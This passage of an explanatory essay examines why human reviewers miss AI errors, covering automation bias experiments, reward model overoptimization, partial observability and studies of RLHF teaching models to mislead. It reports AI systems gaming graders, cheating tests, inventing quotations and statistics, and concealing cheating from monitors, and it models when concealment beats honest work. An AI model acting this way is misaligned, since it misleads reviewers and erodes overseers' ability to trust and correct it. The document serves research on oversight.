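Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a checklist marking each of five answers right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, labelled at random as coming from a colleague or an AI. The proposed grade was always wrong. In the harsh version the student had four answers right and deserved 8, and in the lenient version the student had one right and deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

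For harsh grades, the average distance was 1.38 points under the colleague's label and 1.58 under the AI label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 36%. For lenient grades, the label made no statistically significant difference.

This is cleaner evidence of automation bias than the puzzles provide, since the work, the grade and the checklist were the same under both labels. The error was also in plain view, so the teachers didn't need more skill or time to find it. But the bias was modest. A teacher who left the harsh grade alone would have been 3 points from the fair one, and even when the grade was labeled as a colleague's, the average teacher ended up about 1.5 points away. Most of the failure would have happened without any AI. Each teacher also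 reviewed only one grade, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias grows or fades with practice.

Teachers' stated distrust of AI did little to stop them accepting its harsh grading mistakes. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, however, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. These findings can both be true if trust predicts which people defer more, but even sceptics defer when a strict grade looks like the work of a rigorous examiner. Goulas and colleagues favour a similar explanation, but they asked about the grader's competence only after the teachers had graded, and teachers who had just let a grade stand had a reason to call the grader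 competent.

### When the prose is better than the facts

Shaw and Nave think that fluent, confident answers make people less vigilant, but they didn't vary how fluent the chatbot was. Their experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of fluent writing from the effect of a persuasive explanation or of the chatbot itself.

We should expect fluency to affect reviewers because it used to help them predict errors. Suppose that one in ten drafts from human writers contains a serious error, and that careless writers produce both errors and clumsy prose. If 60% of wrong drafts are clumsy and only 20% of sound ones are, then a clumsy draft has a 25% chance of being wrong and a smooth one about 5%, so it is sensible for an editor to read the smooth drafts less closely.

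Now an AI with the same error rate replaces the writers, and all of its drafts are smooth. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong, but an editor who keeps the old rule assumes the chance is 5%. Without having any opinion about AI, the editor overrates the source and checks too little, which is the mistake Lijo tested on AI reviewers. The numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, which works even if the AI never changes after it arrives.

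Reviewers of AI prose can miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as badly on missing information as on wrong statements. This result alone does not show which effect was responsible. Testing that would require presenting the same errors in rougher prose or under a colleague's name.

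### Good work edited down

People can also make an AI's work worse by changing it. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks, such as evaluating a vendor's contract. Each participant worked either alone or with one of 13 language models of varying strength. Experienced people in the same fields graded the results out of 7. They also graded what the models produced alone on the tasks that required only analysis and writing.

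On those tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5. People working with the weakest models and people working with the strongest both scored about 4.3, although the weakest models scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone and the strongest scored 5 to 6. A model trained with ten times as much computing power scored about half a point higher alone, but the grade for people and model together did not consistently rise or fall with computing power.

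Many of these participants apparently replaced something good, which is a different failure from approving a wrong draft. The closest measure in editorial review is the false alarm rate, but it doesn't count the new errors a reviewer adds while rewriting a sound draft. A desk that responded to automation bias by telling reviewers to change more could make this problem worse.

Merali's result needs some caution because participants used a chatbot as they worked rather than starting from a finished draft, so some may never have seen the model's best answer. Thirteen models is also a small sample for ruling out a trend. Participants worked faster with newer models, and they may have been content with saving time. But a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so many of those using the strongest models would probably have earned more by handing in the AI's answer unchanged.

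### Reviewers who trust AI too little

Psychologists call the opposite of automation bias algorithm aversion, and have found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Radiologists are one of the best-documented cases of too little trust. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The AI alone did better than about three quarters of them, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

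The radiologists gave the AI's predictions some weight, but too little. They also treated those predictions and their own judgments as independent, though both were often based on the same scan. Two doctors reading the same scan can misread the same shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors who ran different tests.

A person can trust an AI too little and also check too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, yet made less effort when the AI was confident. One of the researchers explained to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people underweighted the predictions mainly because they overrated their own information. So a fact-checker may look at less evidence because the AI seems sure, and then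 put too much faith in that evidence.

Which way reviewers err probably depends on whether they have their own view. A radiologist reads the scan and can compare that reading with the AI's. An editor checking an AI draft often starts from the AI's version of events and may have nothing to compare it with unless they open the reporter's notes. Editorial review therefore seems more like Shaw and Nave's puzzles than like radiology, though an editor who knows the subject well is closer to the radiologist.

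### A better model and a less watchful reviewer

Every effect in this section can raise the miss rate when an AI improves for reasons unrelated to its reviewers. Errors become rarer, reviewers trust the AI more, and its prose gets smoother. Gérard Cachon, a professor at the Wharton School, adds an economic reason. Employees who know that the AI is nearly always right expect careful inspection to rarely find anything, so they inspect less carefully, and the employer has to pay more to make them inspect.

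A simple calculation shows how quickly that price can rise. Suppose that checking a draft costs an employee effort worth *e*, that a share *p* of drafts is wrong, and that a careful check finds the error with probability *d*. If the employer pays a bonus *B* for each error found, checking is worth the effort only when

$$B > \frac{e}{p\,d}$$

When *d* is 80%, the bonus has to exceed 12.5 times the cost of a check if one draft in ten is wrong, and 125 times if one in a hundred is. The ideal reviewer in the previous section counted other people's lost time as their own. An employee may not, and may therefore stop checking even when an escaped error would still waste a lot of other people's time.

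Readers do not necessarily see more errors when reviewers are less vigilant. Suppose a desk that reviews 1,000 drafts a day replaces its AI with one that errs in 2% of drafts instead of 10%, and its reviewers behave like the searchers who could not correct their answers. Their miss rate rises from 19% to 31%, but the number of errors published falls from 19 a day to about 6. The miss rate would have to exceed 95% for the desk to publish more errors than before from the same number of drafts. However, if the better model leads the desk to publish five times as many drafts, about 31 errors get through each day. In both cases, the miss rate rises even though the AI does not adapt to the reviewers.

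The test for tired reviewers, mixing old drafts into the day's pile, can also show whether a new model has made them less watchful, if the desk knows which old drafts are wrong. If reviewers miss more of these after the switch than before it, they have become less watchful. If they catch as many as before but an audit finds that more of the new model's errors get past them, those errors are probably harder to see than the old model's.

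## How selection by approval favours the errors reviewers miss

Rare errors, trust in the machine and smooth prose raise the miss rate by changing how reviewers work. The miss rate can also rise while every reviewer stays exactly as careful as before, if the AI comes to produce more of whatever reviewers approve. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Reviewers' verdicts affect what the AI produces later.
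2. Reviewers approve some kinds of wrong draft more often than others.
3. On some drafts, the AI can make the text look right more easily than it can make it right.

When all these premises hold, the remaining errors shift toward the kinds reviewers miss. Each premise fails in some workflows, and even when all of them hold, readers may see fewer errors than before.

### Two rounds of copying

The imaginary news desk's 1,000 daily drafts include 80 with visible errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 with buried errors, of which they catch 30%. Suppose the AI's developer now retrains it to imitate the drafts that reviewers approved. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses the training of AI systems as a form of natural selection, and gives training only on accepted outputs as the simplest case. If a kind of draft makes up a share $x_i$ of the output and reviewers approve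 it with probability $a_i$, its share after one round is

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,a_i}{\sum_j x_j\,a_j}$$

provided the new model reproduces the approved mixture exactly. The denominator is the same for every kind of draft, so it cancels when we compare two kinds. Reviewers approve 70% of drafts with buried errors and 10% of those with visible ones, so each round multiplies the odds of buried against visible errors by 0.7/0.1 = 7. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and rise to 1.75 and then 12.25. Buried errors therefore go from 20% of all errors to 64% and then 92%. The miss rate goes from 22% to 48% to 65% and would level off at 70%, although no reviewer has become any worse at catching either kind.

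The number of errors that readers see depends on whether the AI can learn to get the 100 wrong drafts right. If it can't, perhaps because each of those stories needs a phone call it cannot make, 100 drafts a day stay wrong and retraining changes only the kind of error in them. If it can, and reviewers approve 95% of sound drafts, then 855 of the 877 drafts it copies in the first round are sound, and both kinds of error become rarer.

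| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, in both cases | 22% | 48% | 65% |
| AI cannot get them right: errors caught | 78 | 52 | 35 |
| AI cannot get them right: errors escaped | 22 | 48 | 65 |
| AI can get them right: errors caught | 78 | 13 | 4 |
| AI can get them right: errors escaped | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The desk's managers can count the errors that reviewers catch but not the ones they miss. In both cases, the managers see fewer corrections and a higher approval rate, so they will probably conclude that the AI has improved. They are wrong if the AI cannot get the stories right, because readers are then seeing three times as many errors. If it can, the AI has improved, but the managers overestimate by how much, because caught errors have fallen by 94% and missed errors by only 62%.

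The size of the fall doesn't settle the matter either. A fall from 78 catches to 35 could mean that 65 errors now escape each day, or that errors of both kinds have fallen by a little over half and only about 10 escape.

Real desks will usually fall between the two cases, with an AI that learns to get some of the stories right. After two rounds reviewers miss 65% of wrong drafts, so the number of wrong drafts has to fall from 100 a day to below about 34 before readers see fewer errors than at the start.

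### Approval can select without training

A newsroom that rents its model from a large developer may doubt that its verdicts on drafts change the model, because the developer never sees them. Developers can also choose not to train on a verdict. According to Hochberg, when OpenAI's monitors flag misbehaviour in a training sample, the company leaves the sample's reward unchanged, because penalising the misbehaviour might select for concealment.

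But people can select for approval without training a model on it. Before Meta released Llama 4, it privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A developer who uses such votes to choose which version to release is selecting for approval.

An author can do something similar with a single paper by submitting it again after a rejection. If each reviewer approves a flawed paper with probability *m*, and *n* reviewers judge it independently, the chance that at least one approves it is

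$$1 - (1 - m)^n$$

If reviewers miss 20% of errors, an author who makes five independent tries has a 67% chance of getting at least one error past review. If the paper's errors are as hard to find as the desk's buried ones, two tries give the author a 91% chance.

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates how much resubmission helps flawed papers, because some flaws are obvious to every referee and others to none. In the extreme case, every referee misses the flaws in the same one paper out of five and catches those in the rest. The miss rate is still 20%, but five attempts let through no more flawed papers than one does. Revision between attempts, however, can make approval more likely. Suppose each set of reports helps the author hide the remaining faults, so that the chance of approval rises from 20% to 30%, 40%, 50% and finally 60%. The chance that at least one of the five attempts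 succeeds is then 93%.

Resubmission helps sound papers too, but it makes acceptance a weaker sign that a paper is sound. Suppose half of all papers are flawed, and on each submission referees accept 50% of sound papers and 20% of flawed ones. If authors submit each paper once, 29% of accepted papers are flawed. If they resubmit rejected papers for up to five tries in total, 97% of sound papers get in, and 41% of accepted papers are flawed.

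So verdicts also influence later output in some workflows that don't train on them, though less strongly. The effect of retraining compounds because each round starts from the output of the last. Resubmitting a paper improves only that paper's odds, and the author's next paper starts again at 20% unless the author has learned what referees overlook.

### Reviewers have to miss some errors more than others

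A high miss rate does not by itself change the mix of visible and buried errors. If the desk's reviewers caught 78% of both kinds, the multiplier would be 1, and buried errors would remain 20% of the total through any number of rounds. The same would be true if reviewers missed nearly all errors of both kinds at equal rates.

In practice, reviewers miss some kinds of error more than others, as players of the baggage-screening game did with the rarest targets. Programmers also miss predictable kinds of error. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people checking a program wrote 2.4 simple tests on average and didn't try complex inputs such as very large numbers. A program that fails only on large numbers would pass most of those tests.

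A better objection is that reviewers also learn. If the AI can't get the hundred stories right, the number of buried errors that reviewers catch rises from 6 a day to 28, and people tend to find common errors more easily than rare ones. Suppose their catch rate for buried errors doubles to 60%. The multiplier then falls from 7 to 4, so the drift slows, but it continues until they catch buried errors as often as visible ones. Reviewers also can learn only from errors that somebody discovers, so an editor who approves an invented source and never hears about it has no reason to read the next story differently.

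The drift can also begin with an error that nobody has seen yet. If one error in a million is of a kind that reviewers approve seven times as often as the rest, that kind still makes up less than 2% of errors after five rounds of copying, but most of them after eight. Hochberg derives a similar delay and concludes that a correction may work for some time before it fails. Copying only changes how often the model does things it already does, whereas reinforcement learning moves the model directly towards whatever earns more reward, so it can create kinds of error that the original model never made.

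### Drafts that the AI cannot get right

For many drafts, the easiest way for a model to win approval is to do the work correctly. A model that can add up a column of figures gains little from disguising a wrong total. Anyone who argues that training for approval favours hidden errors has to explain why it wouldn't favour correct work instead.

Hochberg's answer depends on the task. In his model, an AI agent can work honestly, cheat openly, conceal its cheating, or report that a task can't be done. A monitor detects open cheating with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with a lower probability $d_K$, and the agent loses its reward if caught. Concealment also reduces the agent's payoff by $c$, measured as a fraction of the reward, so it is better for the agent than open cheating when $d_O - d_K > c$. At the desk, the detection rates are 90% and 30%, so concealment is better than open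 cheating if it reduces the payoff by less than 60% of the reward.

Whether concealment also beats honest work depends on *w*, the probability the agent assigns to the task being impossible. An honest attempt earns $(1-w)(1-e)$ on average, where *e* is the cost of the effort. A concealed cheat earns $1 - d_K - c - k$, where *k* is the basic cost of cheating. Concealment therefore pays better when

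$$w > 1 - \frac{1 - d_K - c - k}{1 - e}$$

For the desk, we can ignore *c* and *k* and set *e* at 0.05, since reviewers reject 5% of sound drafts. The threshold is then 26%. If the AI has at least about a three-in-four chance of getting a story right honestly, honest work is rewarded more and review works as the editors intend. On harder stories, faking is rewarded more.

When the AI has no honest way to finish a story, faking it is worthwhile even if reviewers catch most fakes, because an honest failure and a rejected fake both earn nothing, while an occasional fake gets through and is rewarded. If cheating has only small downsides for the AI, reviewers have to catch nearly every fake to remove the advantage. A penalty on top of the lost reward can help, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. In Hochberg's main example, the penalty has to be more than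 8.7 times the reward.

Developers can instead reward the AI for reporting that it can't do the task. An editor would then have to accept "we could not confirm this" as a draft, and the AI's reward for it would have to be higher than its expected reward for inventing something that has a 70% chance of passing review. Somebody also has to check a sample of those reports, or the AI will decline stories it could have written.

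The order of training seems to matter. Hochberg simulated a single network that had to handle both possible and impossible tasks, and introduced the penalty and the reward for reporting together. By the end of training, honest reports had not replaced concealed cheating in about half the runs with one training method and in all the runs with another. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this in nearly all runs.

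Some direct evidence suggests that AI agents will report honestly when that option is clearly open to them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding agents whose instructions conflicted with a test they were supposed to pass. Five of the seven models cheated to pass the test, in 88% of their episodes overall. After the researchers added one sentence saying which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The experiment changed the instructions but not the training, so it can't show how agents behave after months of being rewarded for passing.

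### Goodhart's law and the reward model

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives examples from machine learning, such as user ratings that stand in for helpful conversation and unit tests that stand in for working code. Reviewers' approval is the same kind of measure.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly a reward model stops being useful as a language model is trained to score well on it. Labels from people would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It compared up to 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the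 gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising, a pattern the researchers called overoptimisation.

One of their two methods, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, much as a news desk might produce many drafts and forward the most promising. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold scores followed

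$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they began. The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how fast it goes wrong. Under best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

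Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the model may keep giving them higher scores after the extra words have stopped helping. Random mistakes in the reward model can't explain the fall. If its score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for high scores would partly select for lucky noise, but quality would still rise with the score.

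Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Dividing the training into *k* stages and collecting new labels for each should also help, adding an estimated $\beta d \log k$ to the final score.

These results date from the GPT-3 generation of models, and they leave out the failure that matters most for human review, in which a rater chooses an answer that only appears to be what they want. The experiment treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so it couldn't test for this, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. A reviewer may well notice that an overoptimised answer is bad and reject it. But if the reviewer can't see what is wrong, fresh labels from the same reviewer will repeat the mistake, and a more accurate reward model will copy it more faithfully.

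*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so removing that model doesn't solve the problem. The paper uses GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of feedback. With *M* comparisons and a limit *K* on the divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

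$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

Developers should therefore let the model move further from its starting point only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. Under this law, the model improves slowly as feedback increases. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain that 600 comparisons support would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. The formula fitted the experiments well, with up to 300,000 comparisons, but a 70-billion-parameter gold model again stood in for people.

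In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), one model produced solutions to reasoning problems and earned reward according to how a second model, the evaluator, answered questions about them. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the first model had learned to write wrong solutions that led the evaluator to answer "yes". Supplying the correct answers for 10% or even 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Human reviewers may not share this evaluator's tendency to say yes, but the result suggests that a small amount of ground truth can do much to prevent this kind of failure.

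### When reviewers see less than the system

Reviewers miss some errors because they never see the evidence that would reveal them. If an AI searches an archive for a quotation and finds none, its log records the failure, but the editor may see only the finished story. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF under this condition, which they call partial observability.

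Let $G(s)$ be the true value of what the AI did, *s*. The reviewer sees only an observation $O(s)$, forms a belief *B* about what might have produced it, and rates the work by its average value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

Training that treats these ratings as if the reviewer had seen everything will maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of *G*.

Suppose a story is worth 1 with a genuine quotation, 0.6 with no quotation, and −1 with an invented one. The editor can't tell genuine quotations from invented ones, but after years of working with human reporters, believes that 95% are genuine. The editor therefore rates any story with a quotation at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. When the AI can't find a quotation, inventing one raises the story's rating from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowers its true value from 0.6 to −1. The editor's belief is reasonable, and more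 time with the text wouldn't improve it.

A behaviour's average rating equals its average true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If the behaviour with the best ratings is not also the truly best one, it must have larger average overestimates than the truly best behaviour, smaller average underestimates, or both. Lang and colleagues call the harmful form of larger overestimates deceptive inflation, and the harmful form of smaller underestimates overjustification. An invented quotation is deceptive inflation. Overjustification would be an AI spending its effort documenting checks on facts nobody doubts, which impresses the editor but leaves less effort for the reporting.

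When verdicts are yes or no, the average overestimate is the share of all drafts that are wrong but approved. Deceptive inflation then means that more errors escape review than would under the truly best behaviour. Fewer may still escape than before training, so the theorem is consistent with the better outcome at the news desk, where readers see fewer errors each round.

An editor who learns of enough invented quotations will become more suspicious. In the example, quotations stop improving the rating once the editor thinks fewer than 80% are genuine. But the editor still can't tell genuine quotations from invented ones, so the AI loses its incentive to find real quotations as well as to invent them.

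Developers can sometimes do better by modelling what reviewers see. Suppose they know that editors believe 99% of quotations from press conferences and 80% of anonymous ones, and that genuine quotations of either kind are equally valuable. If editors rate the press conference quotations 0.38 higher on average, the 19-percentage-point difference in belief implies that a genuine quotation must be worth 0.38/0.19 = 2 more than an invented one. Developers can then use the AI's logs to identify the quotations it invented and penalise them, even though no editor spotted any.

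This requires an accurate account of what editors believe. If the developers wrongly think that editors believe 90% of anonymous quotations, they will estimate the difference as 4.2 instead of 2. If editors trust every quotation equally, their ratings contain no information about the difference. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback can sometimes determine the true values up to a constant, but in other realistic cases some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback the developers collect.

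### Whether the effect will grow

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now heads the Alignment Research Center, expects approval to become a less reliable guide as models improve. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he and Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). They said that training rewards models for high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that systems can notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

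In the interview Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, the host summarises Christiano as thinking that better graders and fixes for known tricks will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano worries more about controlling systems much more capable than people, and he gives no single current approach better than even odds of achieving that. That problem is very different from reviewing work at a news desk, but both depend on whether a person can recognise bad work.

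Baum (2026) argues more generally, in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, that if an agent earns reward for finishing a task and loses some only when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule, further training can make it better at evading the monitor. A better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive. The habit could also spread to tasks where it isn't rewarded. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests that a model rewarded for exploiting faulty grading on a few training tasks may go on to do so elsewhere. In that case, hidden errors would also appear in stories the AI can get right.

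Older evidence on model size suggests otherwise, but it offers little reassurance about the far more capable models of 2026. Gao and colleagues optimised models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the larger one overoptimised no more than the smaller. They warned that neither was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that were.

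Other researchers think that better information removes most of the effect. Wen and colleagues had found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll let the model and the reward model read the whole text, and failed to reproduce part of that finding. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that models often act on it when they have enough information to be right. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that people short of time can't check long documents either. This is true of many reviewers, but it doesn't justify withholding the full document from the model.

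Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which models were rewarded for passing a visible coding test and penalised when a detector found signs of deception in them. In a separate group of 29 runs without the penalty, 21 ended with a gap of more than 30 percentage points between results on the visible test and on the full set of tests. With the heaviest penalty, only 13 of 90 did, so strong oversight mostly reduced the problem instead of hiding it. But of the 67 penalised runs that looked clean on two versions of the detector's score, 33 still had a gap of more than 10 points. A gap can come from honest failure as well as from cheating, so these runs can't show that the penalty taught any model to hide cheating.

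Much of the disagreement is about how many drafts the AI can't get right. A model with the reporter's notes, a searchable archive and a way to ask questions will have to fake fewer stories. The news desk's readers benefit once fewer than about 34 of the original hundred drafts are still wrong, even if nearly all the remaining errors are hidden. They can lose that benefit if the desk gives a better model harder stories, because the number of wrong drafts can rise above 34 again.

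## Experiments and incidents in which models were optimised for human approval

If selection by approval favours hidden errors, reviewers should miss a larger share of a model's errors after developers train it for approval. A test of this needs people to judge the model's work from before and after the training, and ground truth to check those judgments against. It also needs a copy of the model trained on the ground truth, in case any training would have the same effect. Wen and colleagues included all of these in a study presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. It is the most direct test of the idea on people, but critics later found serious problems in its training code.

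### The same reviewers before and after training

The experiment used two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. Both tasks had ground truth, because several people with no time limit had already determined the correct answers to the questions, and each puzzle came with 34 tests on average.

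Wen and colleagues trained the models with three different rewards. For the questions, one reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments, and another was trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their puzzle. Passing these tests was a good proxy for a hurried reviewer's approval. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

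Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, reviewed the answers. They had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten engineering and computer science students reviewed the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training, and none of them judged the same problem twice.

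| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The miss rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each comparison, so a change in the mix of problems can't explain the rise. Because the models barely became more accurate, reviewers let through more wrong work in total, as well as a larger share of it.

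Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of the reviewers made more mistakes after the model's training, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. They seem to have tried as hard as before. People checking programs spent 558 seconds on each one after training, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests. People checking answers used their full three minutes both times.

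Reviewers had only three minutes, though, so finishing an average story would have meant reading about 1,250 words a minute, several times faster than most people can. Even before the model was trained on people's verdicts, the reviewers misjudged more than 40% of the answers, compared with 50% for random guessing. After the training, they misjudged more than half. The programming result is better evidence about real review, because those reviewers started out reasonably good at the job.

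The wrong answers also changed in ways that fit these results. Before training, the model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence or switched from defending one option to defending the other within the same argument. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. On a question about the effects of moving funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong option with made-up statistics, and the reviewer cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

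Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a reviewer tried, although the model had no access to those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but the reviewer recognised only the untrained model's program as wrong. The trained model also divided its code into fewer functions and used more tangled logic. Reviewers found this code harder to follow and relied more on their own tests.

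Wen and colleagues then trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people review 160 of the problems. Accuracy improved, and the miss rate rose much less than it had under the other rewards. For programs, this is good evidence that the other rewards had caused the rise in missed errors, because reviewers also became more confident and better calibrated. The evidence is weaker for questions. There the reward depended only on choosing the right option, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and reviewers often answered that they were unsure, which the study counted as not approving. Unconvincing arguments therefore kept the miss rate down even when reviewers hadn't found anything wrong.

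### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and began by running the original code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they report reproducing the training half of the result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even before reinforcement learning, the published starting model chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

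The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 86 to 88% did not. The reward models were given none of the story and scored only the answer and the argument. In most cases, then, the model lacked the information to answer and the reward model couldn't check what it said, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

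The critics reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the whole story to both the model being trained and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the instructions. The model being trained now had to reason before choosing an option, and the reward model could see which quotations came from the story. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%.

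The critics also ran a version that kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the fall in the original run depended on the older model or its instructions. The critics treat this as the end of reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition is narrower than the original complaint, because people can also be misled more often when approval rises and accuracy stays the same.

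In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A model that has to keep its programs short may learn to write dense code, which is harder to review even if the model has no incentive to mislead. The critics didn't rerun this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of its effect. They also didn't rerun the version trained on people's verdicts about arguments. A single run took eight powerful graphics processors about three days, and they had an academic budget.

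The study's largest gap is that it had no human reviewers. It argues that a model has to fool its reward model before it can be expected to fool people, so a run in which reward and accuracy rise together should be safe. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show what share of wrong answers reviewers would approve. In the corrected run, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody knows how many of those a person with three minutes would have approved.

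### The reply, and what survives

In a reply that accompanied one version of the critique, Wen's team said they had built flaws into the reward models on purpose, to imitate flawed human supervision, and had never instructed a model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They said a reward model without the story represented a person who has no time to check a long document, and added that cutting long texts is common in widely used training software and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They conceded that there is room for debate about where unintended deception begins.

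The paper didn't make any of this clear. It presented the training as a standard procedure and didn't mention that the stories were cut. An appendix lists what each reward model was given, and the story isn't on the list. But the appendix also leaves the story off the answering model's list, even though that model was given part of it, so readers couldn't have worked out the difference.

The critics are right that the experiment doesn't show what ordinary RLHF does to a model that has the information it needs. The reply is also right that many reviewers can't check everything, but an AI at a news desk will usually have the reporter's notes even when the editor doesn't open them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave the story either to both models or to neither. No one in this exchange has tested the arrangement closest to a newsroom, in which the writer has the full text and the judge doesn't.

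The problem in the training code doesn't change what people saw, so the finding that they approved more of the wrong answers and programs after training still holds. But it does change the explanation. Most of the question-answering runs amounted to the case in which the AI cannot get the draft right, where the selection argument predicts the most harm, while the corrected run is closer to the case in which the AI can get it right.

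The corrected model's wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 per hundred during training. If people had reviewed its answers, and their miss rate had risen as it did in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%, they would have missed roughly 24 errors per hundred answers before training and 20 afterwards. Readers would have been slightly better off, even though the reviewers had become much worse at catching errors. In the original run, where about half the answers were wrong throughout, the same miss rates imply that missed errors rose from about 22 to 35 per hundred answers.

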